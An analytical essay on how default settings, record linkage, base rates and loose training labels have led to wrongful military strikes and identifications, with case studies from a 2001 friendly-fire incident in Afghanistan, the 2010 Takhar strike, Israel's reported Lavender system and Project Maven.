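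A *default* is the value a device uses when nobody has entered another one. A navigation receiver's own position is a reasonable default, since most people who switch one on want to know where they are. It was close to the worst possible default for a controller choosing where a bomb should land, because it supplied coordinates that could go straight into the radio call. A blank screen would have been inconvenient, but the controller would have had to measure the target again or find the earlier note.

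The wrong coordinates were also hard to spot. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so if a controller stands at 31.500 degrees north and the enemy is two kilometres further north, the target is at about 31.518 degrees. Both readings begin with the same digits and are valid positions in the right district. The bomber's crew could have caught the mistake only by comparing the coordinates with the known position of friendly troops.

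Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, list reduced uncertainty as one benefit of satellite navigation. Here it was also a drawback, because a user who feels less uncertain has less reason to check.

The senior defence official who described the error to Loeb called it "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and said the Air Force and Army had a serious training problem. Training would have helped, but it depends on a tired person remembering an unusual feature under fire. The receiver would have been safer if it had displayed the words "own position" beside the numbers, or shown no numbers until the user chose what they were for.

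The explanation is plausible but comes from anonymous officials. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* attributes the same account to unnamed Defense Department officials, who may include Loeb's source. US Central Command declined to discuss the cause with Loeb while it was still reviewing the investigation.

Only the American death toll is well established. In *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*, published that day by the Pentagon's news service, Rhem (2001) reported three Americans killed and 19 injured. An official summary of that day's briefing, *Defense Department Report, December 5*, adds five Afghan fighters killed. Loeb later gave the same number of deaths, with 20 Americans and 18 Afghans injured. The Los Angeles Times, however, put the Pentagon's initial Afghan toll at six and found that the real figure was probably about 25,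 the number given by one of Karzai's bodyguards and by Karzai's brother. A Central Command spokesman saw no reason to dispute it and admitted, "We do not have good numbers."

The higher figure is more convincing because it came from people who knew the men, while the Pentagon had no proper count. It is still an estimate, since the explosion left some remains that nobody could identify.

### Missile parts in place of batteries

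Nobody died in the third case. In March 2008 the Pentagon announced that it had sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman nuclear missiles by mistake, instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The assemblies contained electrical fuzing equipment, which helps set off a warhead, but no nuclear material.

According to the Pentagon, the Air Force moved the parts from a missile base in Wyoming to a warehouse in Utah in 2005. They were shipped to Taiwan in 2006. Regular stock checks should then have shown that four sensitive items were missing, but American officials took more than a year and a half to understand what had happened.

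Taiwan reported a problem with the delivery, but American officials at first took this for an ordinary mix-up over batteries. They were looking at an order for batteries, so they assumed Taiwan had received the wrong ones. The episode shows how strongly a supply record can shape the way people interpret later evidence. A description or photograph of what was in the containers could have settled the matter much sooner.

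In June 2008, after an inquiry into the case by Admiral Kirkland Donald, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its most senior general. The inquiry also considered an incident in August 2007, when a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. In both incidents, staff assumed that the weapons or parts they were handling were the correct ones, and nobody checked them closely enough.

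The parts sent to Taiwan could not have exploded as a nuclear weapon, so the shipment was hardly a near miss. But a warehouse that ships fuzing equipment instead of batteries could also ship the wrong ammunition or a faulty part to a unit in combat.

### AI in supply and maintenance

Militaries now use AI in logistics largely to predict which parts will soon fail, so that mechanics can replace them first. The programs look for warning patterns in sensor readings and repair histories. The US Air Force, for example, has used software from the company C3 AI to do this for aircraft. In 2022 congressional auditors found that the American services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, two decades after the Pentagon adopted it as policy.

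Some of the best-documented faults are in the records that such programs need. In 2020 the same auditors examined ALIS, the logistics system for the F-35 fighter, and found that electronic records for parts were often wrong or missing. ALIS could therefore mark an aircraft as unfit to fly when mechanics knew it was safe, and squadron leaders sometimes decided to fly it anyway. They may have been right each time, but crews who regularly overrule false warnings could easily overrule a true one. These faults came from ordinary record-keeping rather than an AI model, but a model trained on the same records could reproduce them.

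Supply data is also more closely connected to targeting than it once was. Besides Maven, which includes logistics data, Palantir built Army Vantage, which combines US Army data on readiness, equipment and personnel. A shared platform makes it easier for staff planning an attack to rely on records that supply clerks created for other purposes, though it does not by itself turn a stock error into a target.

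No public investigation appears to have traced a lethal incident to AI in military logistics. The three older cases did not involve AI, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

The inference is strongest for missing data. Suppose three of ten supply trucks stop transmitting their positions. A program could leave those positions blank, show the last known ones, or estimate the current ones. If it displays estimates the same way as live reports, an officer may believe a road is clear of friendly vehicles when it isn't. That error would combine the missing helicopter data of 1994 with the misleading coordinates of 2001.

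Ding (2024) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review also criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators. The case shows that faulty support software can kill people even when no weapon is involved, but it is little evidence of how a learned model would behave in a supply system.

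Software could also prevent some of these errors. A program could warn a controller who was about to send the receiver's own coordinates as a target, or tell fighter pilots that a friendly flight had no listed time. The first warning would only require comparing two positions, and the second searching for the words "as required", so neither would need AI.

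## Takhar, 2010: a disputed identity match

People move around, swap phones and share names, so it is easy to attach information to the wrong person. On 2 September 2010, an American air strike in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, killed a man whom the US-led coalition identified as Muhammad Amin. Amin was the province's deputy "shadow governor", one of the officials the Taliban appointed to rival those of the Afghan state. People in Takhar said the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, who was helping his nephew run for parliament.

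Most of what outsiders know about the mistake, if it was one, comes from Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) draws on interviews with survivors, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible for the strike. Clark concluded that Amin and Amanullah were two men and that the unit had killed the wrong one, but the coalition insisted that they were the same man.

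### An election convoy

The nephew, Abdul Wahid Khorasani, was on his way to three village rallies with his campaign workers. Campaign placards covered the six vehicles, according to Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing*, a blog post that draws heavily on Clark's report. Aircraft bombed one car and later fired on it again.

In *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province*, an announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the coalition said it had planned carefully "to ensure no civilians were present". The IMU is the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an armed group that fought alongside the Taliban. The coalition also said that several passengers had carried weapons, according to *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), a Dutch blog that reproduces the statement. Weapons would have been weak evidence that the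 passengers were fighters, because the convoy reportedly included a couple of security guards.

Khorasani survived and told reporters from his hospital bed that the dead were his election workers. Clark counted ten dead, including Amanullah. Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011), a summary of an American television documentary, puts the death toll at eight. However, NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) reports that both sides accepted ten.

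### How a SIM card joined two names

A prisoner in American custody gave information that led analysts to a relative, Muhammad Amin. This first step seems to have been right, since Clark agrees that Amin was the deputy shadow governor. The analysts then monitored mobile phones to map a network of people linked to the Taliban and the IMU.

One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul and belonged to Amanullah. According to Clark's report, quoted at length in emptywheel's blog post *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), the analysts came to believe that the SIM card, the chip that gives a phone its number, had passed to Amin. They thought Amin was now using the phone, so when the man who answered gave his own name, Zabet Amanullah, they took it for Amin's alias.

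The published accounts do not make clear why the analysts believed the card had changed hands. The idea was not absurd, because insurgents knew that foreign forces tracked phones, so they had good reason to swap cards. But call records can show only that Amin's phone contacted another phone. To show that Amin was now carrying the second phone, somebody had to recognise his voice or face, or ask a person who knew him.

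The coalition's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, told NPR that its forces had tracked the target for nearly six months. Tracking a phone for longer mostly gives a better picture of where its owner goes. If the owner was Amanullah, six months of accurate tracking made the strike more precise but did not make the identification more likely to be right.

When Clark pressed the special forces officers about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they said they had been "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name. They considered the technical evidence irrefutable. It may well have been irrefutable about the phone, but they also needed to know who was holding it, because the law permits an attack on a fighter.

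### The evidence for two men

Amanullah had fought the Soviet occupation in the 1980s and later joined the Taliban, but he laid down his arms in 2001 and then did human rights work. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* describes him living openly in Kabul, where he studied English and computing and owned part of a pharmacy. Stamps in his passport put him in India for medical treatment when the analysts believed their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan.

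The best evidence is that Amin turned up alive. Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist then at Harvard, interviewed him in Pakistan in March 2011 and found that he carried an identity card in Amin's name and could describe family relationships recorded in the special forces' notes. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes the network's account of a further check, in which Clark obtained biographical details of Amin from the special forces and compared them with accounts from Amin himself and two independent sources.

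Amin also told Semple that he and Amanullah had discussed the election by phone about two days before the strike. If the Americans had a recording of that call, it should have shown them that Amin and Amanullah were two different men. But this detail rests on the word of Amin, a Taliban commander with an interest in embarrassing the coalition.

Clark had met Amanullah, the victim, in 2008, and Semple had worked with him on a project documenting war crimes. These connections might have made the two investigators more willing to believe he was innocent, but they also meant that both knew he existed, which the analysts apparently did not. The strongest check didn't depend on their opinion of him, because to pass it, an impostor in Pakistan would have needed to know the family details in American files.

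### "We knew"

The coalition looked into the strike within days. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reports that a team of Afghan and coalition officials concluded that the target had been in the car, but could not rule out civilian casualties. The team's leader, Italian brigadier general Luigi Scollo, said the remaining question was why an election official or candidate was travelling "with a known terrorist".

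The candidate was there simply because he was travelling with his uncle. But the team regarded the identification as settled, so it treated the candidate's presence as suspicious instead of as a reason to recheck the identification.

By then the coalition had already used Amin's supposed death to describe someone else. On 5 September, ISAF Joint Command's *UPDATE Taliban district commander confirmed* (2010) named a man called Attallah as Amin's replacement and said he too was dead. By the coalition's own dates, Amin died on a Thursday and Attallah died the next day. The Taliban may have filled the post that quickly, but if Amin was alive, it was not vacant for the reason the coalition gave. An analyst who later read both entries might take the second as confirmation of the first.

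General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition's forces, was just as certain when Frontline asked what had made the military think it had the right man. "We didn't think, in this case, with respect, we knew," Petraeus replied. Clark (2011) prints the exchange in *Kill or Capture 3* and suggests that this public support may have made the error especially hard to admit.

Dorrian added that the evidence included confirmation from a family member, according to *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011), a New York Times story. NPR reports that the military claimed to have firm proof but said publishing it would endanger its intelligence methods.

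Some facts fit the coalition's version. The governor of Takhar, who called Amanullah innocent, told NPR that Amanullah had kept in touch with some Taliban fighters. According to CJR's *What Really Happened in Takhar*, the district chief said Amanullah had recently returned from a long trip to Pakistan, and the coalition had said its target came from Pakistan that spring. Families and neighbours can be wrong as well. Nadir Nadiry, of Afghanistan's human rights commission, told the newspaper that he had sometimes confronted NATO over a killing and then seen information that showed he had been naive.

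The New York Times also reported, as if it were one of Clark's findings, that a Taliban leader had used the dead man's name as an alias. This seems to be a misreading, because in the passages that other outlets quote, Clark attributes the alias theory to the analysts and rejects it.

It is much more likely that the analysts confused two men who knew each other than that the coalition's version is correct. Amanullah certainly existed, so the coalition can be right only if he led a public life in Kabul while commanding insurgents in Takhar, and the man Semple met was a well-briefed impostor. The secret evidence may still be better than anything made public.

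No court has decided who the dead man was. Habib Rahman, who lost five relatives in the strike, asked the High Court in London to examine whether a British police agency had helped compile the coalition's list of people to capture or kill. Clark (2014) explains in *The Takhar Case* that the judge dismissed the claim in November 2013 for lack of evidence about the agency's role. The agency did disclose that anyone who wanted to use its intelligence for military targeting needed its express approval.

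### Why one wrong join spreads

*Record linkage* means deciding that two entries describe the same person and combining them. Hospitals do it when a patient moves house and registers again. The entries need something in common, usually a phone number, a name or a physical feature such as a fingerprint, and each of these can cause a different kind of error.

Phone numbers can be matched exactly, but a number belongs to a SIM card, which people can lend, sell or leave to a relative. Names are common and have many spellings. English accounts of this strike give the same candidate's name as Abdul Wahid Khorasani, Abdul Wahid Khurasani and Abdul Wahab Khorasani. A program that required identical spellings would count three candidates, while one that accepted similar spellings would combine them but might also add a neighbour with a similar name.

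Fingerprints stay with the body, but a finger never leaves exactly the same print twice, so the software calculates how similar two prints are, and somebody chooses the score that counts as a match. A low threshold identifies more people whose prints are smudged, but it also wrongly matches more prints from different people. Even a correct match shows only that the same person gave a print before. If a clerk typed the wrong name then, that name will come up with the match.

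A false join does more damage over time because later information goes into the combined file. In a simplified version of the Takhar case, one file describes a Taliban official who commands fighters, and another describes a man in Kabul who goes by the name Amanullah, drives north in August and meets groups of men in villages. An analyst who combines the files sees a Taliban official who uses a false name, hides in the capital and has gone north to meet his fighters. The observations in the second file are still accurate, but the analyst now interprets them differently.

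The unit also treated the other passengers as insurgents. Its officers told Clark that they regarded anyone found in a target's company as an insurgent, according to IPS's *UN Tally Excluded Most Afghan Civilian Deaths Night Raids* (2011), a news agency report. The mistake about one SIM card thus led the unit to misidentify ten people. Clark asked American military lawyers whether being near a listed target was enough to reclassify a presumed civilian as a presumed fighter.

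Analysts can separate the files later only if someone recorded where each item came from and they have a reason to try. The most useful warning is a contradiction, such as one person appearing in India and northern Afghanistan in the same week. A program could easily search for that, but it would have needed Amanullah's travel records, and analysts who thought his name was an alias had little reason to look for a real person's passport.

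### A watch list with 2,000 names

The Takhar error came from a judgment about one phone. Biometric screening makes so many comparisons that it can produce false matches even when everyone enters the data correctly. The following example is illustrative, but the size of the list is realistic. In a leaked document, IPS found 2,058 names on the coalition's capture-or-kill list for October 2009.

Suppose soldiers scan the fingerprints of 10,000 people at checkpoints and compare each person's prints with those of 2,000 people on a watch list. Ten of the people scanned are on the list, and the system finds nine of them. When it compares prints from two different people, it wrongly reports a match once in every 100,000 comparisons.

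But each innocent person goes through 2,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a false match is 0.99999 to the power of 2,000, or about 98%. The system therefore flags roughly 2% of the 9,990 innocent people, about 198, along with the nine who are really listed. Only nine of the 207 alerts, or about 4%, are right.

This surprises people because "one error in 100,000" is the error rate for a single comparison between two strangers, not for an alert. An alert's reliability also depends on the share of people in the crowd who are on the list, which statisticians call the *base rate*. The same system's alerts would therefore be far more reliable at the gate of an insurgent camp than at a market. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were on the list and the system still found nine in ten, it would flag 900 of them and about 178 innocent people,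 and roughly 83% of the alerts would be right.

Doubling the list to 4,000 names would nearly double the number of innocent people flagged, to about 392, so adding doubtful names "to be safe" makes every alert less reliable. A tenfold improvement in the matching software would help a lot, but even with the original list, it would still flag about 20 innocent people for every nine correct alerts.

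Watch lists can still be useful. Picking out 207 people from 10,000 saves a great deal of work if the next step is a conversation and a second look at the prints. Suppose a second check wrongly confirms only one innocent person in 100 and keeps all nine real matches. About two innocent people would remain, and more than 80% of the confirmed alerts would be right. But this works only if the second check uses different evidence, so watching the same phone for another month in Takhar would not have counted.

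### Fingerprints without names

American forces collected biometric data, mainly fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of faces, from more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011. GAO reported in 2012 that about 4,000 of the records from 2004 to 2008 had become separated from their identities. Nobody had clear responsibility for keeping the data complete and accurate as it moved between systems. GAO was mainly worried that an enemy fighter could pass through a checkpoint unrecognised, the opposite of the Takhar error, but a record separated from its identity could also be attached to the wrong person.

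Personnel records had a similar gap. The United States paid for a computer system to manage the Afghan forces' staff records and pay, partly to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the system was not connected to the Afghan biometric database, so it could not check whether the biometric numbers in soldiers' records were genuine. The obvious harm was financial, and the auditors did not trace any deaths to the faults they found in either audit.

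Phone records are much more closely connected to killing. The Takhar officers described how they used them. The Afghanistan Analysts Network also pointed to a 2014 report by Firstlook, an American news organisation, that the National Security Agency relied mainly on electronic surveillance to locate people for drone strikes. None of the published accounts of Takhar mention AI, and the analysts seem to have decided on the match themselves.

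The agency did experiment with machine learning on phone records. Leaked slides that The Intercept published in 2015 describe a program called SKYNET, which searched Pakistani phone data for people who travelled and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. One of its highest-scoring results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His job involved travelling to meet militants, and, as in Takhar, contact with insurgents looked like membership. The slides do not show that anyone used the scores to choose people to attack.

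More recent systems identify people by their faces. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel was using facial recognition in Gaza and that the technology had sometimes wrongly marked civilians as wanted militants. The newspaper linked the program to the detention of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers picked out at a checkpoint and later released. This is evidence of wrongful detention, but not of a killing. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people on how likely they were to belong to armed groups, connect software more directly to air strikes.

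## Lavender and Project Maven: the labels that train recognition software

In Takhar, analysts themselves decided that a phone belonged to a Taliban official. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, a program called Lavender identified suspected militants by comparing most of the population with known militants. Project Maven, the American effort that later produced the Maven Smart System, trained software to find people, vehicles and buildings in aerial images. Both Lavender and Maven's software learned from labelled examples. A *label* is the category a person or program assigns to an example used to train or test recognition software, such as "tank" for a photograph or "militant" for someone's phone records.

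### How a program learns a category

Suppose an army wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone pictures. Workers label each of 10,000 pictures of vehicles "launcher" or "other". The program turns a picture into numbers, combines them using millions of adjustable weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the label is "launcher" and the score is only 0.3, training changes the weights slightly so that the picture would score higher next time. After many rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels. Somebody then picks a cutoff, say 0.8, and the software draws a box around anything that scores above it.

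The program's only definition of a launcher comes from the labels. If a worker labels a crane lorry "launcher" and the program correctly gives it a low score for "launcher", the training procedure treats that score as a mistake and raises it.

Loose labelling instructions are more dangerous than careless labelling, which often does less harm than one might expect. If tired workers mislabel 300 of the 10,000 pictures at random, the errors follow no pattern and the correct labels mostly outweigh them. But if the guidelines describe a launcher as "a lorry carrying a long tube", careful workers will label every crane and pipe carrier as a launcher, and the program will learn to do the same. It will then put a box around a crane on a building site. This is a *false positive*, a person or object wrongly marked as the thing being sought. An engineer would find no malfunction, because the program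 would be applying the pattern it learned from the labels.

### What Lavender reportedly did

Most of what the public knows about Lavender's use in the war comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication, Local Call. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI tools for choosing people to attack.

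The officers said Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Developers had given the program data about known members, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics, or *features*.

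A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that nobody outside the military can be sure which features Lavender used. If Lavender used these, the war must have made them less reliable. Evacuation orders and bombing forced people to move, and many lost their phones or lent them to relatives, so behaviour that was unusual in peacetime became common.

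Human Rights Watch also studied a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI about a tool that it believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used *positive unlabelled learning*, in which some people in the training data are labelled as militants and a much larger number have no label. Nobody checks who in the larger group is a civilian. The program looks for whatever distinguishes the labelled people from the rest.

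The method is useful when it is hard to confirm that something does not belong to a category. Biologists use it to look for disease genes, since they know some of the genes involved but can rarely rule the others out. But the simplest versions assume that the labelled examples are typical of everything in the category. A senior officer, identified in the investigation as B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war in Gaza, which was why the military wanted software to find them. The known militants in the training data were probably not typical of the people the program was supposed to find.

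### Who counted as a "Hamas operative"?

One source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Gaza's civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of collapsed buildings. They worked for a ministry run by Hamas, which governed Gaza, but the source did not consider the ministry's employees militants.

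This affects people well beyond the workers whose records went into the training data, because the program then looks for others like them. In the invented example below, each group has 100 people with similar phone habits, and the program receives only the labels.

| Group of 100 people | Actual militants | People labelled "militant" |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a unit that intelligence officers watched closely | 50 | 20 |
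| Resembles a unit that they mostly ignored | 50 | 2 |
| Rescue workers who phone each other after air strikes | 0 | 10 |

The program will rate the closely watched group as the most suspicious and the rescue workers second. The rescue workers' rating will be about five times that of the mostly ignored group, even though half of that group are militants and none of the rescue workers are. More data won't fix this if the extra records are labeled the same way.

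The officers said Lavender also sometimes mistakenly marked police, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Several of these mistakes resemble the one in Takhar, but a program could repeat them thousands of times.

The claim about civil defence workers is important but comes from a single person. B. gave it some support by saying that the program flagged civil defence staff and police officers when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

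### 37,000 people and a moving cutoff

Somebody has to choose the rating above which Lavender marks a person. B. said that the number of people marked changed constantly with this cutoff and peaked at 37,000. Commanders were pressing for more targets, and on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

As with fingerprint scores, a lower cutoff lets in more wrong matches. Suppose the 1,000 people with the highest ratings include 900 militants, and the next 1,000 include 600. Extending the list from the first 1,000 people to all 2,000 would reduce its accuracy from 90% to 75%, and 40% of the people added would not be militants. An officer who had heard that the system was 90% accurate could not see the difference on the screen.

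Four of the six officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. That figure is not a count of Hamas fighters or of people the military attacked. The military denied to the magazine that such a kill list existed.

It is also unclear how long the military used the ratings this way. The officers said permission for automatic adoption of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said the military added tens of thousands of people to tracking systems several weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though officers in different units may have seen different parts of the campaign.

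A false positive could kill many more people than the man the program had marked. Officers said the military usually attacked marked men at home, where they were easier to find, and used software called "Where's Daddy?" that sent an alert when a man entered his family's house. Two officers said that in the first weeks the military allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

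### What the 10% error rate measures

Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The resulting error rate of about 10% is the best-known number in the investigation.

A random sample of that size is large enough for a rough estimate, because with 400 people, chance would normally move the result by no more than about three percentage points. The bigger problem is what the staff counted as correct. According to +972 Magazine, they checked each person's "affiliation with Hamas". The article later describes the other 10% as people who were not members of the military wing, which is a different test, since a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its armed wing. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training team,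 they would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified, and the share of people who were not fighters would be higher than 10%.

If the 10% had held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrong matches. As with the fingerprint alerts in the Takhar section, that is a tiny share of everyone screened, but the relevant figure for an officer deciding whether to bomb a particular house is one in ten.

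The sample also came from a single point in time. The war then changed how people used phones and where they lived, and officers moved the cutoff. No published account mentions a second check of the same kind.

B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given a phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. It isn't clear whether the sample check would have caught these mistakes. A reviewer who confirmed that the named man belonged to Hamas could have marked the case correct even though someone else was carrying the phone.

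### Twenty seconds for each name

After the sample check, officers no longer had to examine why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm from the voice on the phone that the person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the program had probably made a mistake.

This check could catch a phone that a militant had handed to his wife, but not one he had handed to his brother. It was also nearly useless for catching errors caused by the loose label, since a male police officer or rescue worker would always pass. A reviewer who spent a few more minutes on the person's file might have learned where he worked. The next section discusses why people come to trust software after a run of correct answers.

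Approval still depended on an estimate of how many civilians the attack would kill, which may also have relied on weak data. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently posted it by accident. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation thought it resembled data for tracking evacuations and predicting civilian harm, but couldn't confirm how the military used it.

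Some of the officers defended the system. B., who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. This is a serious argument, because angry people make bad decisions and a program doesn't get angry. But a program also applies a bad definition to every file, while at least some human analysts would have questioned a file about a firefighter. Another officer argued that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time and accepted that some attacks would kill the wrong person. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, particularly when the target is a family home and the attacker chooses when to strike.

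### The Israeli military's answer

In a reply to the Guardian, a British newspaper, the Israeli military (IDF) rejected the main claims. It said the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

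The military's reply and the officers' accounts could both be accurate. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. A database that combines intelligence about people could also supply the ratings.

The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is much harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, the head of AI at its Unit 8200 said that a tool found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. Staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. The military had used the tool in Gaza in May 2021. The lecturer also stressed that people made the final decisions. The military might have stopped using the tool or kept it out of target selection, but it didn't say so in its reply.

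*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools. The lecture and its slides make it fairly certain that Israel had software for scoring people. The evidence of how the military used the scores during the war depends much more on what the six officers said.

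### Who labelled Maven's pictures

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with the narrower aim of using software to search drone video for objects, because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. An early version of the program needed people to label pictures, and some of them did not know whom they were working for.

The Intercept (2019) reported from leaked emails that in October 2017 Google, then one of Maven's main contractors, sent raw overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower passed such work to people around the world who did small tasks online. Such crowd-work sites paid as little as $1 an hour, and Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. An account executive confirmed the company's role in Maven and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.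 Customers could choose to identify themselves, but most did not.

The objection to this is partly moral. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers have a right to know what they are working on, especially if it is controversial. Google employees did find out about Maven, several resigned over it, and the company decided not to renew its contract.

Secrecy could also have affected the quality of the labels, though there is no public evidence that it did. These workers were separating buildings, trees and other objects, which takes no military training. But a person who doesn't know the purpose can't tell which mistakes are serious. Confusing a tree with a bush hardly matters, but confusing a farm lorry with a military one might. A worker who knew that could ask for clearer instructions.

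Labelling companies often give the same picture to several people and take the majority answer. If three workers each mislabel one picture in ten, independently of one another, at least two of them will be wrong about the same picture only 2.8% of the time. Voting works well against mistakes caused by tiredness or carelessness, but if the instructions are unclear, all three workers may make the same mistake and agree on the wrong label. Google's engineers improved the instructions during the first month, and the results soon got better, which suggests that the instructions mattered at least as much as the workers' care.

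Similar secrecy surrounded other military data. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) found that the Australian company Appen won $17 million in military contracts between 2005 and 2020, for speech and language data rather than Maven's images. A Somali refugee in Kenya described transcribing muffled recordings for Appen without knowing who wanted them, though this work may not have been for the military. Reviewers sent back transcripts with mistakes. But Somali has several dialects, and a manager recalled that the only dictionary the team could find was Italian to Somali, so even the reviewers must sometimes have struggled to tell what was correct.

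In September 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken over much of Maven in 2022, asked for bids on a data-labelling contract called Sequoia. NGA (2024) valued the contract at up to $708 million over as many as seven years, described it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date, and named Maven as one of the programs it would support. The agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company in Virginia, in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor among the company's partners.

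Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems, so its workers probably know they work for the government. They may also have access to better images and to specialists who can answer questions about them. The public announcements do not include a maximum error rate for the labels or identify who checks them.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

In December 2017, after six months of work, the Project Maven team began trials in the Middle East of a program that searched video from ScanEagle drones. Within a week, the program was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One.

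Software that recognises an object 80% of the time can still feel unreliable to the person watching. In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described an early trial in Somalia. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. If a program recognises a lorry in 80% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box will be missing from about six frames every second. The software also marked far too many things, and analysts soon stopped using it.

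The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which won over some of the doubters. The software did have an advantage, so a fair comparison between it and human analysts has to include what people miss when they are tired.

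When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officers found that Maven wasn't ready for tanks or snow, Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the software overnight. The old training data had a gap, even if every label in it was correct. A program that learns about vehicles mainly from pictures of deserts has little chance to learn what a tank looks like under snow.

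The most widely quoted accuracy figures are from 2024, when Manson reported in Bloomberg that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These figures are now out of date, because image recognition has improved a great deal and the agency has had more than two years to retrain its models.

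These figures also leave out how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones. A program that finds 60 of 100 tanks has missed 40, which endangers friendly troops, but it might also have labeled five tractors as tanks, or 500, and each of those mistakes endangers a farmer.

If people as accurate as the analysts (84%) labelled new training pictures under the same conditions, about one label in six would be wrong. Labellers usually have more time and can compare several images, so their labels should be better, but nobody can assume that human labels are always correct.

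No newer accuracy figures for Maven appear to be public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but its most striking measure is of speed and staffing. In exercises, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't show how often the boxes were right. Manson told Bateman that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable, and that a general assurance about human decisions is not enough.

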